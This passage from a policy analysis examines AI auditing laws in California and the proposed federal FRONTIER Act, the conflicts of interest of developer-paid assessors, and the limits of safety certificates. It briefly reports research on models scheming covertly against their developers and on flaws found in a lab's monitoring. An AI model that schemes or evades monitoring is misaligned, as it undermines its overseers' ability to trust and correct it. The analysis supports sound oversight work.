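The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take into account failure to follow appropriate standards, material misstatements in applications or reports, conflicts of interest that impair independence, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity or competence into question. None of these factors directly concerns what happens to the models, so an IVO could approve a system that later caused a disaster and keep its designation, unless the disaster exposed one of these failings.

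Once designated, an IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance. Outsiders can learn about the verifier from these reports, but not what it found at any company.

Under SB 813, the state does not endorse any AI system or model, and the agency must say so on its website. AB 1405 has a similar disclaimer about registered auditors. SB 813 has no such disclaimer about IVOs, which makes sense because designating an IVO means judging that it has shown expertise.

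### How the liability protection shrank

The 2025 draft of SB 813 offered developers much more. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped protect a developer against lawsuits over injury or property damage. That protection would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification.

By mid-2026, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had analysed a revised version of the bill, in which a new state commission would publish minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The committee described IVOs as "super-auditors" who could judge whether systems met the advanced standards. The final law dropped the commission and gave a smaller job to an existing agency. GovBuddy's summary still describes the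 commission, so it misstates the final law.

The only protection left is one sentence, under which the fact that someone performed an audit in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit alleging that an AI system caused harm.

Two weaknesses in the original idea probably explain much of the retreat. A developer would have chosen and paid the body whose certificate protected it, while the losses from a lax certificate would have fallen on injured people who had no say in the arrangement. There was also no agreed standard for a safe model, so courts would have had to give weight to certificates before anyone knew what they certified.

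Industry opposition can also shrink a bill. SB 53 once required independent audits from 2030, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that this requirement was among the provisions removed "to address opposition concerns". The other bill lost its main reward for voluntary audits.

Mondaq calls the meaning of the surviving sentence unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The sentence may not change much, because American courts already tend to treat following an industry's customary practice as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care, and a judge might well have admitted an audit on the same basis. It does stop plaintiffs from arguing that an audit is irrelevant and companies from arguing that it settles the matter.

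It also doesn't mention the audit's result. Suppose an auditor tells a company that nobody is monitoring its agents, the company does nothing, and an agent then breaks into a bank. The audit would be relevant and would help the bank. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and the supporting documents for at least ten years, so the bank's lawyers could request them. This arrangement benefits careful companies and may hurt careless ones, as a useful legal incentive should, but it also gives careless companies a reason not to commission an audit.

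The sentence covers any audit that follows a standard the agency has identified, whether or not the auditor is an IVO. The agency has to consider existing standards, and if it identified ISO/IEC 42001, an audit against that standard by an ordinary registered auditor could carry the same legal weight as an IVO's. Designation as an IVO would then bring an auditor prestige, and a head start if the state later makes verification compulsory.

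### What the executive order changed

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, California Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the agency earlier deadlines than the legislature had set.

| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the registry of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
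| Recommend changes to AI safety law | None | 16 November 2026 |

The order gives 1 December 2027 as the date for the registry, though Mondaq's summary also gives 1 May 2027 in one place. The order leaves the start of the ban on unregistered audits at 1 January 2029, so auditors will have 13 months when registration is optional.

Xavier Becerra will succeed Newsom as governor in January, before any of the 2027 dates. He could change the order, but the deadlines in the laws would still bind the agency.

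### The November recommendations

The agency delivered its recommendations on time in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. One of the four outside experts who advised on it, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, helped develop the theory of regulatory markets, in which governments license private regulators.

The report's proposals would make California's voluntary scheme compulsory. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into testing procedures and give regulators their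 findings without redactions. Giving regulators unredacted findings would make a large difference, because evaluators now negotiate over redactions with the companies they evaluate.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals under which California would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise. The state would also consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that developers could no longer choose their own. Its caution is understandable, since assignment would take a valuable choice away from developers and require state officials to match a handful of qualified teams to a handful of companies. But assignment addresses a real problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the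 labs, so that the labs will keep working with them. Other industries have tried assignment, and there is some evidence that it makes auditors stricter.

California wants AI companies to hire auditors, but one proposal could discourage them by adding a state surcharge to the fees they pay. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Companies could avoid the surcharge by skipping verification, unless verification became compulsory.

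The report also proposes letting officials order the immediate shutdown of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat. An IVO's finding could presumably help justify such an order, although a developer could challenge it in court.

None of this has legal force, and the legislature could not take up new bills before 7 December. The order had also asked about placing IVOs on site at every large developer, which would have made Amodei's and Altman's pledges a legal duty.

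### Compulsory audits in Illinois and the federal bill

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires annual audits of frontier AI developers from 2028, while California's audits remain optional unless its legislature acts on the November report.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require one of two kinds of outside check, depending on the developer's size. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

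A developer counts as "large" if it has taken more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to check that it follows the framework. The auditor would not need a federal licence, but it would need proven competence, including experience with experts on the safety of such models. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

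A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed IVO. At least every six months, the IVO would judge whether the framework and everything around it are *adequate*. It would send its reports to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer could not see a draft first and negotiate changes. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

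The bill defines mitigation as adequate if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, this gives the assessor a test that a company can fail on substance, but the test is very hard to apply. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $2 billion. If one IVO puts the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If another IVO puts the chance at 3%, the expected loss is $3 billion and the model fails. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between 1% and 3%, and a developer would have good reason to find out which figure each IVO favoured before hiring one.

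### Winning and losing a federal licence

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would have developers correct failings, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is good enough. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding any of the following:

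- the plan is materially misleading;
- the IVO has departed from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a change has compromised its independence;
- models it verified have not achieved acceptable mitigation;
- technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has not met its other duties under the Act.

SB 813 has no equivalent of the fourth ground. An IVO could avoid it by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had not carried out, which gives IVOs a reason to record problems in writing.

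The bill would make a licensed IVO, but not the developer, immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model the IVO had assessed. The one exception is for death or serious physical injury that results from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO knowingly hid a flaw and the model then caused $5 billion of damage without injuring anyone, the property owners could not sue the IVO. The bill forbids such misrepresentation but sets no fine for it.

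There is a case for some protection from liability, because a single disaster could otherwise bankrupt any organisation small enough to be independent of the AI industry, and insurers might refuse to cover the work. Immunity for deliberate concealment goes well beyond what these risks justify.

### What the federal bill would do to state laws

The bill's preemption clause would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

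The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the clause's targets. A state could argue from the word "new" that its existing law survives, but the sponsors plainly did not intend that. The clause would probably not affect California's two auditor laws, because AB 1405 places its duties on auditors and SB 813 places none on developers. The clause would clearly cover compulsory verification, which the November report proposes.

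The bill sets no delay for preemption, so states would lose their powers as soon as it was enacted. Developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and get their first compliance audit. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. If officials and companies used all the time allowed, the first IVO might not start work until about 18 months after enactment, plus the time needed to process an application.

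LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill before two House committees in early September, with no action since it was referred to them on 23 July. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. As of December 2026, the FRONTIER Act is best read as a draft for the next Congress.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Sponsors of the federal bill argue that without it, each state will write its own rules. They want uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. If Illinois accepts one kind of audit and California later demands another, a company could need both. California responds that the uniform rules don't exist. Newsom's order blames Congress and the president for inaction and says the state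 will continue to act without them. SB 813 reduces the problem a little by telling the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and, where practicable, to accept audits that companies have already had for similar purposes.

Business groups criticized AB 1405 for setting rules before standards exist. Citizen Portal, which reports on public hearings, quotes Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce calling the bill "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supports the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on and called the bill a good first step.

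Bennett has the stronger argument on registration, because the agency will not check an auditor's competence before issuing a number. But waiting has drawbacks too. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and sees the two laws as groundwork for later requirements. Europe imposed requirements first and had to postpone them, partly because standards and assessors were not ready. If California makes audits compulsory, it will at least have a list of auditors and a record of complaints about them.

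The FRONTIER Act would instead address missing standards by licensing verifiers to develop their own tests. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law, since capabilities and good practice will change. California's November report would have the state write the standards and leave only the tests to IVOs. That would make results easier to compare, but the state would have to update the standards as the technology changes.

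Under either approach, companies may do only the minimum needed to comply. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework will pass a company with a weak one. To address this, the federal bill sets minimum requirements for frameworks and, for the very large developers, has an IVO judge whether the framework is adequate. But the developer would still choose among competing IVOs, and an IVO that required less would be cheaper to satisfy.

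Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and also supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that licensed verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes", because the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable. But the bill concerns disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a lax IVO could go for years without one. The threat of revocation will therefore work only if the Under Secretary looks for bad assessments before a disaster exposes them. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, but how often that happened would depend on the budget and independence of an office that does not yet exist.

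| Scheme | Who approves the auditor | Is the audit compulsory? | Legal effect | What ends approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 registration, California | The Government Operations Agency registers auditors without judging their competence | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | An unregistered auditor may not do covered audits | A violation, after notice and a chance to correct it; the accountancy board handles accountants |
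| SB 813 designation, California | The Government Operations Agency, under criteria due by May 2027 | No | An audit to an identified standard is relevant in a harm lawsuit but does not decide it | Suspension or termination, under procedures due by May 2027 |
| November 2026 recommendations, California | The state, through a licence | Yes, for large developers | None yet; IVOs would give regulators unredacted findings | Loss of independence or expertise |
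| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Nobody; the developer picks a competent third party | Yes, every year for large developers | The developer publishes a redacted report and faces fines if it skips the audit | There is no approval to lose |
| FRONTIER Act verification | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, through a licence | Yes, for very large developers | An IVO's warning can lead to an emergency order; the IVO is immune from most lawsuits | Any of six findings, including that models it verified lacked acceptable mitigation |

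## Can an assessor paid by the developer be trusted?

Under both California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act in Congress, AI developers choose and pay their own assessors. Auditors of factories, bonds and medical devices have worked on similar terms for decades, and in one case economists have measured how inaccurate the auditors' reports were.

### How the pressure builds up

The pressure toward leniency starts before any testing, when the developer chooses an assessor. The developer can ask several assessors how they would do the work, and may pick the one with the lightest methods simply because they take up less staff time. Demanding assessors then get fewer contracts, so the market can become more lenient even if no assessor lowers its standards.

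How the assessor is paid can add to the problem. Few people would defend a bonus for a clean report, and SB 813 rules it out. A flat fee is better, but if it is too low, the assessor must cut corners or lose money. The assessor may also earn much more from other work for the same client, which gives it a reason to overlook problems. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

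In AI, access can matter more than money. Outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Even an evaluator that charges nothing, as Transluce does in its pilot at OpenAI, needs access to have anything to publish, and a record of inside work helps it recruit staff and persuade donors. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, classes evaluators under contract to a developer as second-party. ISO/IEC defines the term differently, but this usage separates invited evaluators from researchers who need no invitation.

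An assessor may also want to be hired again. OpenAI refers to "sustained relationships built on trusted access" with outside testers. An evaluator who already knows a company's systems finds problems faster, but a continuing relationship gives it future work to lose. Its employees may themselves hope for a better-paid job at the developer.

### The price of an honest report

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects four more years of work, worth $4 million in all. It then finds a serious flaw. If reporting the flaw would halve its chance of keeping the client, doing so would reduce its expected income by $2 million.

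Now suppose that only 5% of false reports ever come to light. A penalty deters the auditor only if 5% of the penalty is more than $2 million, so the penalty has to exceed $40 million. The general rule is:

penalty needed > cost of honesty / chance of detection

If 20% of false reports came to light, $10 million would be enough.

A penalty of $40 million is ten times what the auditor hopes to earn from this client. A small firm would go bankrupt long before paying it, so the penalty deters the firm no more than a smaller fine that would also bankrupt it. The loss of other clients might be a stronger deterrent. If the auditor had ten clients like this one and would lose them all over a single exposed lie, it would have $40 million of future fees at stake. That is a reason to trust large audit firms a little more than small ones, but very few companies build the most advanced models, and an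 auditor's other clients may also prefer leniency.

The example leaves out conscience and professional pride, and many AI evaluators chose the work because they fear what AI could do. It also treats a report as either true or false, but an auditor can ask a narrower question or choose a milder adjective, and nobody could prove that the auditor had lied.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether changing these incentives changes auditors' reports is a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

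Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

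These safeguards did not work. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported.

The study covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed four things:

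- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

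The remaining plants kept the ordinary system. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under both systems. The figures below are calculated from the researchers' estimates for all pollutants combined.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
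| Readings that independent checkers found within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and a passing result became much more reliable evidence for the regulator. Even if ordinary auditors never failed a clean reading, at most 66% of their passes were correct, compared with the 56% of all readings that were within the limit. Under the reformed system, up to 92% of passes were correct.

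Ordinary auditors also seem to have invented readings that narrowly passed, presumably because these attract less attention than readings far below the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the independent readings. Under the reformed system the auditors' share fell to 39%, against 14% of independent readings, so some invention continued.

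Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution when the new rules applied, so better auditors did not cause the improvement. This is the most useful result for AI, because much of the debate about AI evaluators is about whether particular people are trustworthy.

Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at the others. The dirtiest plants had cut the most, and they had good reason to, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants.

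The audit market in Gujarat closely resembles the one for AI, because the client chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it. But auditors and checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same points against a legal limit, and nobody has an equivalent way to measure deception by a model. No regulator has a record of shutting down AI developers over bad audit results, either. Making auditors more honest might therefore give the public more accurate reports about AI without making the models safer.

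### Bond ratings and web seals

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies and banks that sold bonds paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted, and that AI audits risk repeating the mistake. The US government's inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

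That figure shows that the ratings were bad but not why, since many people with no fees at stake also misjudged the American housing market. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite give better evidence about the cause. One found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and that the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by bond issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

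Credit ratings are probably the closest match to audits of advanced AI. Like AI evaluators, the rating agencies had a few large, repeat customers and rated products with a short history, but they had more power because regulators had written their ratings into financial rules. After the crash, the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment up front, and Congress restricted the other services they could sell to clients, but issuers still chose their raters.

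Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, studied a much cheaper form of certification, the privacy seals that websites display. Sites paid TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, for its seal. Using a security company's data on site safety, Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. In 2014 TRUSTe settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped its promised annual recheck in more than 1,000 cases.

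Edelman's finding could apply to a voluntary mark for AI products that is cheap and easy to get. Careful companies may not bother with such a mark because their customers already trust them, while the companies that most need to reassure customers will seek it. The finding has little bearing on METR or Apollo, which examine a few famous companies in depth.

### Breast implants and aircraft

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland, the German certification company that was PIP's notified body, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

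Victims sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. The court left liability to national law, and national courts then reached different results. Germany's highest civil court rejected a claim, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, about a decade after the litigation began.

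PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, as TÜV Rheinland has said, and the certifier need not have gone easy on PIP to keep a client. But a certifier that announces its visits in advance, and gets paid whether or not it finds anything, has little reason to look for trouble. The case closely resembles assessment under the EU AI Act, where providers of biometric systems will usually choose and pay their notified body. It also resembles a test of an AI model on material that the developer has selected. The EU has since required notified bodies to make surprise visits to makers of medical devices at least once every five years.

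The Boeing 737 MAX is a weaker parallel. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, let Boeing employees act on its behalf in certifying Boeing's aircraft. Software on the 737 MAX could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey published by congressional investigators, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

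Boeing's engineers are more like an AI company's own risk assessors than like METR's team at Anthropic, which does not work for Anthropic. But the FAA relied on Boeing because Boeing's people understood the aircraft best, and governments have the same problem with AI developers. After the crashes, Congress kept the delegation system but gave the FAA the right to approve the individuals involved and banned interference with their work.

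### What AI evaluators report

Others have echoed Rif Saurous of METR, who spoke of "soft pressure" on evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both of the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators, whom she did not name, tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost" (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

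METR and Redwood provided better evidence in their report on the Hugging Face break-in, because they wrote about their own work. According to Reuters, they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They edited its structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by those conclusions. Their motive seems to have been public-spirited, since a company that regrets inviting investigators may not do so again, but the report's wording still depended partly on how a developer might react.

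Reuters also saw a contract that stops an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without consent. That is a normal term between companies, but what a developer regards as confidential may be the evidence that its model is dangerous. Developers have also discussed having employees watch the embedded teams, which might discourage an employee from tipping off an evaluator.

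Evaluators do publish findings that are unwelcome to companies. METR and Redwood reported flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI invited METR back. NPR reports that outside evaluators' work has raised public awareness of AI risks, and that a recent report on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's model development alarmed people in the field. SecureBio says it has released reports on models separately from the developers. These cases show that developers do not control everything evaluators say, but not whether the reports would have been harsher if evaluators had nothing to lose. Duflo and colleagues answered that question for pollution audits by measuring the pollution again, and nobody has yet done the same for a paid or invited assessment of an AI model.

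Evaluators have also tried to set conditions for their own work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from a group of research organisations, published six days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of modern AI. They want AI companies to meet at least five conditions:

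- Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and never make a reward depend on the findings.
- Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions are narrow and temporary.
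- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that they can expect to survive bad news.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

The fourth condition addresses the problem in the worked example most directly, because it protects what an honest evaluator would otherwise lose. But the signatories still let the developer choose its evaluator. A developer could meet all five conditions during an assessment and then hire someone else when it ends. Many signatories work for evaluators, so they know the problem from experience and would also benefit from more access and steadier funding.

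### Can disclosure solve the problem?

The easiest remedy is to have evaluators declare their conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers such declarations, among other matters. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, points out in his blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the checklist question covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months.

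He cites METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while the checklist recorded "No". His source is METR's own disclosure of how it did the assessment, so METR appears to have volunteered something the checklist didn't ask about. That is to METR's credit, but it suggests the checklist's question is too narrow.

Bak-Coleman's other complaint is about competitors. AEF-1 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but would not bar the work. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines.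 A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

Better questions would close these gaps, but disclosure doesn't change the incentives. In the worked example, an auditor that printed its fee on the first page would still lose $2 million by being honest. Everyone in Gujarat knew that plants paid their own auditors, but the reports stayed false until the researchers changed how auditors were paid. Disclosure does help readers judge how sceptical to be. It can also put pressure on the developer, as Transluce's promise to publish each refused request for access probably does.

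### Paying from a common fund

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Koivula and Tlaie propose something similar and cite the history of Germany's TÜV organisations. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. That origin did not prevent the PIP scandal, which involved TÜV Rheinland, one of the TÜV organisations.

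A common fund can pay a flat fee that covers the cost of the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. A developer then cannot punish a critical evaluator by withholding payment, but it can still refuse further access, which is the greater threat to organisations that need access more than fees. A fund that only AI companies pay into could also shrink if they disliked the results. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their pool themselves, so their trial can't show who should finance one permanently.

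Some evaluators don't take developers' money. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage runs, refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives. AVERI took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Evaluators that refuse developers' money can end up depending on donors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum are tied to the AI industry through their funders and through staff who move between the evaluators and the industry. A donor with a stake in an AI company has an interest in the findings, though a less direct one than the company has. Governments could fund the work instead, but their budgets change with elections.

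### Assigning assessors and checking their work

If an official assigns the assessor, an adverse report no longer affects whether the assessor gets the next job, and the $2 million cost of honesty in the example falls towards zero. A rule that only forces clients to change auditors every few years is much weaker. Gujarat had such a rule, but an auditor with a reputation for leniency could move to another plant.

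Assigning assessors is harder in AI because there are so few of them. In the second year of the Gujarat trial, 34 audit firms were available for a fairly routine job, while OpenAI's four assessors each have a different speciality. Developers have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once, to protect trade secrets. That would shorten the list further, as would excluding evaluators with ties to a competitor. An official might be left with only one or two qualified candidates, so choosing at random would make little difference. If California adopts its advisers' idea of assigning verifiers, it could begin with routine work, where there are more firms to choose from.

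Repeat checks may be easier to arrange for AI models than for factory emissions. A developer can store the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, so a second team could run the same tests on it, whereas a chimney's emissions differ from one week to the next. The second team would need the same access as the first and should not be competing for its contracts. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings could not take over the audits they were checking.

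But the second team may get a different answer for innocent reasons. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative beyond the test settings. If two honest teams can disagree widely, a disagreement isn't evidence that either slanted its report. Repeat checks would work now for simple measurements, such as how often a model refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests. To check a judgement about whether a model would deceive its developers, someone would have to reread the evidence and ask whether the conclusion follows, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

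### Making assessors liable

Holding assessors liable is the obvious way to supply the penalty in the worked example, but it is slow and uncertain, as PIP's victims found. A court must also find negligence, which is hard to show when an evaluator has only worded a doubt softly. If judges imposed $40 million penalties on small nonprofits, the careful ones might stop doing the work. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

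The Gujarat trial suggests that a small penalty auditors expect works better than a large one they don't. The regulator could always strike off a dishonest auditor, but was unlikely to. Under a bonus scheme in the trial's second year, the worst auditors earned only 10,000 rupees less per audit than the year before, but they knew that a fifth of their readings would be rechecked. Duflo and colleagues found signs, though not experimental proof, that this scheme improved accuracy on its own.

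They could not separate the effects of their other changes, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, repeat checks do little, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Higher fees from a central pool do little without checks, because a plant can secretly offer the auditor more. Random assignment fails if the fee is too low to cover any measurements. If an AI scheme adopted only the common fund, which developers seem to like best, developers would still choose the assessor and nobody would check the report. A public overseer of auditors could do both.

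## What can a certificate say about an AI model that keeps changing?

The auditors in Gujarat knew what to measure because the law set a limit for each pollutant. An assessor of an AI model must first decide what to certify, and the developer may replace the model within months. Even an honest, well-paid assessor can issue an accurate certificate that covers the wrong thing or soon applies only to a version nobody uses.

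### Four things an assessor could certify

A buyer who asks for a safety certificate could want any of four statements about a developer and its model.

| What the certificate covers | Evidence the assessor needs | Do present methods support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's procedures | Policies, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Yes, and ISO/IEC 42001 auditors already do this |
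| A test result | The exact version and settings, the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rules | Yes for simple tests with agreed scoring, much less for long, open-ended tasks |
| A safeguard's performance | Attacks by skilled people on the system as customers use it, with a record of their time and access | Partly: an assessor can report what these attackers achieved, but others may do better |
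| A conclusion that the risk is acceptable | All of the above, a list of the dangers, an estimate of each, and a limit set by someone with the authority to set it | Not for the most serious risks |

Test results are the easiest of these to check, because a second team can repeat the test. But a result for a fixed list of dangerous requests doesn't show how the model responds to requests that aren't on the list.

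Tests can measure a risk, but they cannot settle whether to accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' aims. The two organisations reported that a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. An assessor could repeat the tests and certify the reduction, but somebody must still decide whether the remaining scheming is acceptable.

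### Why a passed test proves less than it seems

A test can show that a model is able to do a difficult task, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the instructions, tools and time it had. Someone with more skill or patience might succeed with the same model. Tests of dangerous capabilities therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas a safety certificate needs an upper bound.

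Repeating the test helps up to a point. If each attempt at a dangerous task has the same chance *r* of success, the chance that the model fails all *n* attempts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. After 300 failures in a row, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that *r* is below about 1%. But if people then make 100,000 similar attempts a month, as many as 1,000 could succeed. The calculation also assumes that people try what the assessor tried, and a determined attacker will look for something that works better.

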